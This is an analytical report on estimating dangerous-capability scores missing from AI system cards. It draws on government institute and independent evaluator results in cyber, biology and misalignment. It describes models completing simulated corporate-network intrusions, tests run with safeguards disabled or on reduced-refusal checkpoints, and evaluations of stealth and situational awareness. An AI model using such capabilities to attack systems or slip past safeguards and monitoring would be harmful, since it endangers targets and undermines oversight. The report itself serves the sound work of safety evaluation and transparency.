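# Using outside evaluations to estimate dangerous capability results missing from AI system cards

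## Gaps in system cards and what it means to fill them

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to describe what the model can do and how the developer tested its safety. Some developers call it a model card, and Google puts its most detailed safety results in a separate framework report, but "system card" can refer to any of these. Much of the safety material covers dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, chiefly in biology, chemistry, cyberattacks or autonomous operation. Such a test might require the model to find the fault in a virology protocol or break into a simulated network. The score is usually the share of questions or tasks the model completes.

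System cards often lack a usable number for a dangerous capability result that readers would expect to find there. This report calls such a result withheld, whether or not the developer ran the test. The term does not imply anything about the developer's motive. Government institutes and independent evaluators test many of the same models, benchmark operators publish leaderboards, and anyone can run an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download. Scores from these sources can help estimate the missing one, which statisticians call imputation.

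### From a score to a verdict

Developers run these tests to decide whether a model needs stronger protections. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one version of the procedure. The company defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For instance, a model reaches the first cyber level if it helps attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". No benchmark measures this directly, so Google's staff run "early warning" tests and compare the results with an alert threshold set below the critical level. If a model crosses the threshold, they test further and judge whether it has reached the critical level, allowing a safety margin for the limits of their tests. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework 3.1* (April 2026) adds a second kind of level, the Tracked Capability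 Level, in some domains.

Developers make at least two judgments to turn a score into a verdict, and the rules for those judgments change. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks under an earlier version of Google's framework. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it under the next version, although it scored higher on a set of laboratory biology questions and about the same on a virology test. Google's explanation is that the new threshold tracks real-world harm more closely. That may be true, but a reader who saw only the two verdicts would have guessed that capability fell.

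### Kinds of gap

The largest gap occurs when a model has no system card at all. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, apparently violating promises it had made to governments. A spokesperson replied that the model had undergone pre-release testing, so some results existed, but outsiders could not infer from the missing card how high or low they were.

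A gap is more informative when the developer skips a variant and points to a sibling model's results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on results for Gemini 3 Pro, on the ground that Flash is the less capable model. If that ordering holds in each dangerous domain, Pro's scores are an upper bound on Flash's. The inference is weaker when the untested model is the newer one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) carries over a conclusion from Gemini 3.7 Flash because the company found no "material increases in performance" in the relevant domains, though it advertises gains in software engineering. The older model's results give a rough central estimate for the newer one but no upper bound. In both cases, Google is in effect imputing the missing results without stating an uncertainty.

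A developer may also leave out a whole domain. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) states that xAI does not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities, and bases its judgment of low risk on existing nonproliferation regimes. The later *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists CBRN, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation as the dual-use capabilities assessed, but not AI research and development. The lack of cyber results from Z.ai for GLM-5.2 is another example. An untested domain provides no bound on the model's capability, so any estimate must come from outside scores or from the model's results in neighbouring domains.

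Some system cards give a verdict without a score, which puts a numerical bound on the result only if the threshold is a published number. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model passed the cyber alert threshold, did not reach the critical level, and was more capable in cyber than Gemini 3 Pro. Google had reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 challenges in an older hard set and none of 13 in a newer set. Google did not name the tests behind the comparison, but if we assume that Gemini 3.1 Pro did no worse on either set, it solved 11 or 12 challenges in the older set and anywhere from 0 to 13 in the newer one. The first range is narrow because Gemini 3 Pro had already solved nearly all of the older set. The second range rules out no possible score, and the newer set covers the tasks that matter most for the next threshold.

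Sometimes a score exists but belongs to another checkpoint (a version of the model saved during or after training). xAI ran all the evaluations in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) on a "near-final release checkpoint". For Gemini 3 Pro, Google ran its full CBRN suite and outside groups ran their safety tests on an earlier version. Google DeepMind then ran general benchmarks and limited extra CBRN tests on the final version and found no material change. This is the mildest gap because the published score is a good central estimate, and the uncertainty comes from whatever changed in the last stretch of training.

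Results from tests run only with safeguards on are harder to interpret. Safeguards include refusals that the model learned in training and system-level safeguards, which are filters around the model that block requests or answers. Both lower the score without lowering the underlying ability, so the score is a lower bound on what the model could do if someone got past them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) warns that some developers report only such results, though it singles out no card. It is better to test a helpful-only model, a version without learned refusals, or at least to switch the filters off. Google did something similar for Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026. *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model's published cyber scores come from runs without guardrails. These scores include 88.2% on a test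 of finding vulnerabilities and 54.8% on a test of judging whether attackers could exploit them.

Finally, developers drop benchmarks between generations. With Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind retired every cyber evaluation from its earlier cards except its "key skills" benchmark, because the others added little information beyond it. The old scores still give a rough lower bound for newer models, provided that capability has kept rising. If Google's reason is right, this gap should be among the easiest to fill, because results on the key skills benchmark would predict results on the retired tests well.

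### Numbers and verdicts in Google's reports

Google assesses the same five domains for each flagship model, so readers can see which results it publishes as numbers each time. The table compares the results summary in the Gemini 3 Pro report with the corresponding table for Gemini 3.1 Pro three months later.

| Domain | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
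| CBRN | Verdict | Verdict |
| Cyberattack | 11 of 12 older challenges, 0 of 13 newer ones | Verdict, with "increase" over Gemini 3 Pro |
| Harmful manipulation | Verdict | Highest odds ratio for changing beliefs, against a non-AI baseline: 3.6 |
| Machine learning research | Verdict | Human-normalised average on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks: 1.27 |
| Misalignment | 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges, 1 of 4 stealth challenges | Almost 100% on three awareness challenges, otherwise a verdict |

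The model improved between the November summary and the February card, but the card no longer gives counts for cyber. For manipulation and machine learning research, the February card adds figures that the November summary lacked, along with the comparable figures for Gemini 3 Pro (an odds ratio of 3.6 for manipulation and a RE-Bench average of 1.04). Anyone who imputed a number missing from an earlier summary can therefore sometimes check the estimate against a later card. Both columns give only a verdict for CBRN, though the full November report also charts the model's accuracy on three public multiple-choice benchmarks. The findings of Google's expert red-teamers, which carried more weight in the decision, are described only in words. Even a published fraction can be incomplete. The November report describes five stealth evaluations in its methods, but its summary scores the model out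 of four.

The newest of these reports, for Gemini 4 Argon, is much longer, at 217 pages by thezvi's count in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a blog review of the model's documents. Google, which announced the model on 30 September 2026, concluded in the report that it "cannot rule out" that Argon, without mitigations, is approaching critical levels in cyber and biology and a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. That wording neither sets an upper limit on the model's capability nor establishes that it reached any of those levels. thezvi found many of the report's scores impossible to interpret, so length alone does not close gaps. Outside testers could do little to fill them at first, because Google limited Argon to a group of trusted cyber defenders, as The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model* reported.

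### What audits of the cards found

STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025, is the most detailed standard for this kind of reporting. They consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies, and arrived at 28 criteria for chemical and biological benchmarks. The criteria fall into six groups: relevance to a threat, construction and grading of the test, elicitation, performance, baselines for comparison, and interpretation. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing budget. Several criteria address the gaps above, including those on reporting the exact model version tested, the safeguards active during the test, and the number of runs and the uncertainty. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a poor test can earn full marks if the developer describes it well.

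In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard in October 2025 to three reports from that spring, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the evaluations, two analysts scored each criterion independently and settled differences with the third author, then sent the results to the companies for objections. They picked these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so the results overstate how well the industry reports its evaluations. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least in part by one or more reports, and 8 of those were met in full. No report met the other seven, which include a full account of elicitation and a statement of what evidence would overturn the developer's conclusion. Individual evaluations met fewer criteria than the reports did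 collectively. OpenAI's best-documented test met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part, Anthropic's met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19.

One of their case studies shows how these details affect the numbers. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting problems by the research group SecureBio, using a format in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, where the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format could probably no longer distinguish the two models, and a reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that virology ability had not improved.

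Two audits from 2026 cover more ground in less depth. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, has seven expert reviewers grade nine companies on 37 indicators. Six of these indicators make up the "Risk Assessment" domain, which includes dangerous capability evaluations, elicitation, trials of how much a model helps human novices, and external testing. In this domain, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D-, and Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The index also criticizes xAI for having no data on AI research and development. The grades average expert opinions about each company's practice, so they indicate where gaps are likely but not how many there are.

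*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 published results, most of them unrelated to dangerous capabilities, across 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores diverged by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Imputing missing developer scores from outside scores requires models that have both, to show how the two relate. Such models are scarce, and their two scores often disagree.

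Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reviews eight developers and finds that the most common biological tests in their recent system cards are publicly described benchmarks, which outsiders may be able to run themselves. However, new models quickly reach scores near the top of these benchmarks, and we learn little about real-world risk by filling in a missing score of that kind.

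### What developers must publish

Two sets of rules adopted in 2025 establish minimum disclosure requirements. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories send a full safety and security report to the EU's AI Office. They have to publish only a summary with high-level descriptions of the results, and only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may leave out material that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

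California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of third-party evaluators. Developers may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must then describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Neither set of rules requires a score on any particular test, so a qualitative conclusion may well satisfy both.

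McCaslin and colleagues suggest a stricter arrangement for details that could help an attacker. The developer would leave them out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement in their place. Readers still wouldn't see the details, but they would know that someone without a stake in the model had.

### Imputation and its neighbours

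Imputation means estimating a missing value from related observed values, with a stated uncertainty. It differs from replication, in which a second party repeats a test to check a developer's published number. System card results often cannot be replicated because, as McCaslin and colleagues note, they may depend on private models, tests or scaffolding (the harness, or software that gives a model its tools and runs it through the test). Imputation also differs from forecasting, which concerns models or events that do not exist yet. An imputed score is for a model that has already been built, and the developer may have the actual score on file.

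Let *m* stand for a model and *b* for a test. The developer score D(*m*,*b*) is the score that the developer obtained for *m* on *b*, or would have obtained in its own test. The outside score X(*m*,*b*) is a score that anyone else obtained for *m* on the same test or a related one. A model for which both scores are known is an anchor model. To impute a missing D, we adjust the model's X using the relation between X and D among the anchor models. The definition of D has to specify the checkpoint, the safeguards and the elicitation, because otherwise there is no single number to estimate.

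The virology scores allow a small test of adjusting outside results with an anchor model. Suppose OpenAI had withheld its 59% for o3. Using SecureBio's 44% unadjusted would have given an estimate 15 points too low. For o1, the anchor, the developer score exceeds the outside score by 59 − 35 = 24 points. Adding that difference to o3's outside score gives 44 + 24 = 68%, which is 9 points too high. The adjustment reduces the error, but it assumes a constant difference between the two formats, and scores on the easier one were apparently close to their limit. A single anchor also provides no way to estimate the likely error from the data.

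### Why a result is missing

The reliability of an imputed value depends on why the real value is missing. Statisticians group the reasons into three types, a classification that goes back to Donald Rubin's work in 1976. For example, a teacher might have homework marks for every pupil but exam marks for only some, and want to estimate the rest.

If a teacher spilled coffee over a random handful of exam papers, the marks are missing completely at random. Even the class average is a fair guess for them, because the lost papers resemble the surviving ones. If pupils with poor homework marks tended to skip the exam, but those who skipped would have done as well as classmates with the same homework marks who sat it, the exam marks are missing at random. Despite the misleading name, absence follows a pattern, which the homework marks account for. The class average is now too high a guess for the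 absentees, but an estimate based on homework is sound. If pupils saw their marks and hid the bad ones, the marks are missing not at random. Of two pupils with identical homework records, the one whose exam mark is missing probably did worse.

For system cards, outside scores and the developer's other published results take the place of the homework. Let R = 1 if the developer published D and R = 0 if it did not, and let O stand for everything a reader can observe. The three conditions are then:

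- missing completely at random: P(R = 1 | D, O) = P(R = 1)
- missing at random: P(R = 1 | D, O) = P(R = 1 | O)
- missing not at random: P(R = 1 | D, O) still depends on D after one accounts for O

If a developer skips tests on its small models regardless of how they would score, the scores are missing at random, because outsiders can see which models are small. If it publishes a cyber score only when the score is reassuring, the unpublished scores are missing not at random, and an estimate based on the published ones will tend to be too low. Outsiders cannot tell from the published data which process produced the gaps, because they would need the missing scores to do so.

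## Tests by government AI institutes

The strongest models are mostly closed, meaning the developer keeps the parameters and others can use the model only through the developer's service. Two government bodies have tested such models with more access than the public gets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was set up in 2023 and has tested frontier systems since November of that year. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department and began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Developers sometimes give these institutes a version of the model that refuses fewer requests, so the institutes' scores can be closer to the model's underlying capability than scores from tests of the public product.

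### How the institutes get models and where results appear

According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, a model from spring 2026, OpenAI gave each institute two checkpoints before launch, one representative of the launch model and one with reduced refusals. CAISI's cyber specialists used launch versions and switched to the reduced-refusal checkpoint when the model refused a request. Access can continue after an institute publishes its results, as when AISI received a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview after reporting on an earlier one.

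The results may appear in the institute's own report or the developer's card, or may go unpublished. In late 2024 the two institutes published joint pre-release reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. AISI still lists these reports among its posts. For GPT-5.5, AISI published its own evaluation, and OpenAI's card also gives AISI's scores with margins of error.

The same card describes CAISI's findings in words and gives no scores. GPT-5.5 outperformed earlier GPT models on a set of hacking challenges and a vulnerability discovery benchmark, and the specialists saw a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex. In biology, CAISI found no broad increase in capabilities relevant to national security over the helpful-only version of GPT-5. These comparisons would narrow an estimate of GPT-5.5's results if the card gave the earlier models' scores on the same tests. Without those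 scores, a reader can infer only that GPT-5.5's biology result was probably close to that of the helpful-only GPT-5.

### Narrow cyber tasks

AISI's most usable numbers concern cyberattacks. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's suite has 95 narrow tasks covering skills such as reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography. A typical task is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". The four difficulty tiers are technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* equates apprentice tasks with less than a year of human experience and expert tasks with ten years or more.

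According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, recent models get five attempts at each task. Each attempt is limited to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) in the two lower tiers and 50 million in the two upper tiers. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at expert tasks 73% of the time.

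OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 reports an average success rate of 66.7% (±15.9 points) on AISI's expert tasks, or 90.5% if a task counts as solved when any of five attempts succeeds. Digital Watch reports that AISI's own evaluation put the average at 71.4%. On the same tasks, Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. The scores for both leading models changed by four or five points between publications. All these percentages are consistent with a set of 21 tasks with five attempts each. If so, GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview amounts to three successes in 105 attempts.

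These scores are most useful when models already score near the maximum on the developer's own test. OpenAI did not run its professional capture-the-flag test on GPT-5.5 Pro because the standard GPT-5.5 had already saturated it. The missing Pro score is easy to estimate but uninformative, since it must be near the maximum unless Pro is worse than the standard model. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 still scored 19 points apart on AISI's expert tier.

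The situation is similar for Mythos Preview. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card that the model saturates many of the company's most concrete, objectively scored evaluations. *Section 3*, an online summary of the card's cyber chapter, reports that the model scored 100% on 35 challenges from the public benchmark Cybench. AISI adds a score below the ceiling, 73% on harder tasks. The card's biggest uncertainty about weapons is whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and a cyber score cannot help resolve it.

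### Simulated company networks

Narrow tasks don't test whether a model can chain together the many steps of a real intrusion, so AISI built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of machines with weaknesses arranged along a path of attack. "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system. Neither range has active defenders or defensive tools, and setting off alerts doesn't count against a model.

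Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Epoch AI identifies this stronger April version as the one Anthropic released to participants in Project Glasswing, its programme for trusted partners. The later scores are therefore the better guide to the model those partners used.

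| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | Not solved | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 1, 2 or 3 of 10, depending on the publication | Not solved | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | Not solved |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 12 of 12 |

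GPT-5.5 succeeded on The Last Ones in one of ten attempts in OpenAI's card, two in AISI's evaluation, and three in AISI's post on the pace of progress. With so few attempts, differences of this size mean little. Using a standard 95% interval, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and one in ten with a rate up to about 45%. An imputed score based on one of these results should include that uncertainty.

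AISI's result can help indicate how often GPT-5.5 succeeds per trial, which OpenAI's card omits. The card reports that GPT-5.5 passed 14 of OpenAI's 15 network scenarios (93.33%), where a pass required success in at least one of 16 trials. If trials are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the model passes a scenario with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^16. A model that succeeds in only one trial in ten (*p* = 0.1) would therefore have an 81% chance of passing. AISI's count of one to three successes in ten suggests that GPT-5.5 may have been about that unreliable on long attacks. OpenAI's scenarios differ in length and content from The Last Ones, so AISI's figure cannot be used as the per-trial success rate for any one of them.

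AISI's The Last Ones is also a poor substitute for VulnLMP, OpenAI's test of vulnerability research against widely used, hardened software. AISI designed The Last Ones around weaknesses such as unpatched software and reused passwords, and a model can be good at exploiting those without being able to find new flaws in a browser. On VulnLMP, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 found credible flaws but did not independently build a full working exploit.

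### Zero Energy

By late 2026 AISI had built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents results from the hardest, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. The network, which belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, has separate account systems for corporate, management and research use, and signs or encrypts internal traffic. The model starts on an attack machine without login credentials for the company's systems. Its only instruction is to recover the hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the research domain's administrator account.

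GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and that an unrelated infrastructure fault ended another early. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The median GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

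AISI disclosed that a misconfigured router had made the task easier. It let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal servers without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines, though they still had no credentials. AISI calls this position "assumed compromise". The range ran automated protection software on its machines, but no security team watched the network, and no person or AI responded to the intrusion. AISI had also switched off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the software patches dated from before September.

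For an attack that begins inside an unmonitored network, 12 successes in 12 attempts imply a true success rate of at least about 74%, again using a 95% interval. For an attack from outside, the same result probably overestimates the success rate, and AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version. The result also doesn't show whether the model could evade a competent security team. However, AISI regards the scores as a minimum because a larger budget, better tools or a human guide might improve them. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that the router error alone did not make the range easy.

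Zero Energy can supply a number to go with one of OpenAI's ratings. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* notes that the company rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber under its Preparedness Framework. According to the GPT-5.5 card, a model can meet that definition in either of two ways. One is to carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a high-level goal, which Zero Energy tests almost directly. The other is to develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems, which a single simulated network cannot measure.

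AISI's success rate also doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the released models, because AISI tested them with cyber safeguards disabled. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its own cyber jailbreak tests. That percentage describes the safeguards and can't be used to scale down AISI's success rate, because an attacker who finds one reliable way past the safeguards has access to nearly all of the capability.

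No model in the table has scores on both The Last Ones and Zero Energy, so these results do not show how much the two ranges differ in difficulty. If all we knew about a new model was that it finished The Last Ones in half its attempts, we could expect it to do worse on Zero Energy but could not estimate how much worse.

### Trend charts without model names

AISI has tested many more models than it has published scores for. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 systems, but most of its charts do not identify the models. These charts show a "best-so-far" line, which rises only when a newly tested model beats every earlier one. AISI says the aim is to illustrate broad trends, not to compare particular models or developers.

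Such a line still puts an upper limit on a missing score. Let M(*t*) be the best score among the models AISI had tested that came out by date *t*, and let X(*m*) be AISI's score for model *m*. Then X(*m*) ≤ M(*t*) for every tested model *m* released by *t*. The line gives exact scores only for the record holders, whose names are missing. Any other tested model could have scored anywhere from zero to the line, and a reader may not know whether AISI tested a given model at all.

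The units of a reported result can also be ambiguous. AISI reports that models now exceed PhD-level experts by up to 60% on its open-ended biology questions, on which the experts scored 38%. The best model scored about 61% if the 60% is relative to the experts' score, or 98% if it means percentage points. The lower figure is more likely because AISI expresses its results relative to the expert baseline, but reporting the model's actual score would have removed the ambiguity.

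AISI names the models in its estimates of cyber time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. AISI estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at 16 minutes for 80% reliability. To keep results comparable, AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task, which understates what recent models can do. In February 2026, it estimated that the frontier's time horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend, so extrapolating from it would have underestimated their results. The test suite is also too easy to measure these two models well. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, so the results put almost no upper bound on its time horizon.

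### Gaps in the government record

The US government disclosed much less about its model testing in 2026. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would hand over new models for testing before release. By 11 May the announcement had disappeared from the department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). A broader restriction followed in June. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented a new executive order. CAISI continued to test models internally, according to the story, which also ran in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

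Some publication continued despite the halt. In July CAISI and AISI released a joint cyber assessment of Kimi K3, which appears in AISI's list of posts. Kimi K3 is a Chinese open-weight model, as are GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which AISI has also evaluated. Such reports can fill gaps left by Chinese developers, but filling gaps in the system cards of closed American models requires scores for those models.

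The executive order asks companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials finished the framework for these reviews by the beginning of August and kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explains that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted its Astra model. The government therefore reviewed Astra, but readers of its system card have no right to see the findings.

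The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. Allen (2026) announced the case in September in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The parties reached an agreement that month, but the government later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government gave its latest known position in a letter of 30 October, described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). It had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and considered all of them exempt from disclosure, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July.

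Britain's access also narrowed. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI, the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that similar US bodies did get access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had given the model to no organisation outside the United States. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their next models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company confirmed the request to ITPro.

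AISI kept some access. It had tested GPT-6 Astra before the public release, and it tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, Diario TI reports. All the Zero Energy results AISI announced in December were for OpenAI models, though it expects to test other developers' models in future.

The outside score is missing for Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic's system card reports several cyber evaluations and finds that the model matches or exceeds Mythos 5 across the company's internal suite. Readers lose little for now, but if Anthropic withholds a cyber result for a later model, they will have one fewer recent model with both scores for relating Anthropic's results to AISI's.

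How these gaps affect an estimate depends on whether officials withhold the results for every American frontier model or only the alarming ones. If they withhold only the alarming ones, the scores are missing not at random. The confidential framework might show which results officials withhold.

### The case for secrecy and the reply

The White House argues that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that national security tests may contain classified information. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*, a spokesperson added that the government need not broadcast material merely because it is unclassified. AISI makes a similar but narrower argument, withholding the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Describing exactly how a model nearly produced a dangerous protocol, or which instructions got it there, could help an attacker.

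Protect Democracy replies that Congress and the public need to know how the reviews work because the government could use them to influence which models companies release and who may use those models. Its lawsuit seeks the terms of participation, the participants' identities and the rules for access, and asks the court to order disclosure only of unclassified records. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, another nonprofit, argues that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law here.

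Security is a much stronger reason to withhold test materials and attack methods than to withhold the facts that imputation requires: which model and checkpoint an institute tested, under what conditions, and how often the model succeeded. AISI published all of these facts for Zero Energy and disclosed its own mistake. A score alone can still be sensitive if an adversary could use it to choose which model to steal or misuse, but developers already advertise such scores. For example, OpenAI advertised a perfect result on ExploitBench, a cyber benchmark, in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra.

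## Reports by independent evaluators

Private evaluators kept publishing scores for closed American models after CAISI stopped in June 2026. SecureBio, whose virology test appeared in the comparison of o3 and o1, tests models on biology. The security company Irregular tests them on hacking, and the nonprofit METR studies how well they work autonomously and whether people could lose control of them. Developers often give these groups, like the government institutes, access to a model before release with some safeguards off. Each group runs the same tests on models from several developers, so a report on one company's model can help fill a gap in another company's card.

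Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, gives only a verdict on CBRN risks. In its report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio mentions that Gemini 3.1 Pro had already outperformed every human expert who took the Virology Capabilities Test. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than any other leading model SecureBio had tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score was therefore between the best expert's score and 52.0%.

### SecureBio's biology tests

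OpenAI gave SecureBio access to two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026 and switched off the filters for biological content, but the model kept the refusals it had learned in training. SecureBio ran four knowledge tests on the newer checkpoint. One, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions. Two similar tests cover general molecular biology and a set of human pathogens. The fourth, World Class Bio, has 96 open-ended questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have.

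SecureBio had broader access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group on 26 June. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers both the launch candidate and a helpful-only version, which SecureBio calls "railfree". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes SecureBio's results for the next model, along with some comparison scores for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
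|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 52.0% | about 54% | 57.8% |
| Molecular biology | 56.2% | about 60% | – |
| Human pathogens | 64.7% | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| World Class Bio | 53.2% | 67.6% | 61.6% |

Scores usually rise from one model to the next, but Astra scored six points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on World Class Bio. If Astra's score were missing and we used GPT-5.6 Sol's as a lower bound, the bound would be too high.

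SecureBio also compares the models with human experts. GPT-5.5 beat every expert on the first three tests and all but one on World Class Bio, where the exception had answered only two questions. Experts often answered only some of the questions, so the comparison does not set a single human score that a model must pass. It also stops being informative once a model beats every expert. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are both at the 100th percentile in virology, so a card that gave only the percentile would not show the difference between them.

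### Refusals as missing answers

Published scores can also be incomplete, because a refusal gives no direct evidence of whether the model could have answered the question. On the human pathogen test, Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions, GPT-5.4 refused 35%, and GPT-5.5 refused 0.1%. Evaluators can count refusals as wrong answers, which tends to understate the model's ability, or they can report a refusal-corrected score, which is the accuracy on only the questions the model answered. Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 both had higher refusal-corrected scores than GPT-5.5.

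Let *r* be the share of questions the model refused and *p* its accuracy on the rest. Let *q* be the accuracy it would have had on the refused questions, which nobody observed. Its accuracy without refusals would be

A = (1 − r)p + rq

Since *q* is between 0 and 1, *A* lies between (1 − *r*)*p* and (1 − *r*)*p* + *r*. This range has width *r*, however well the model did on the questions it answered.

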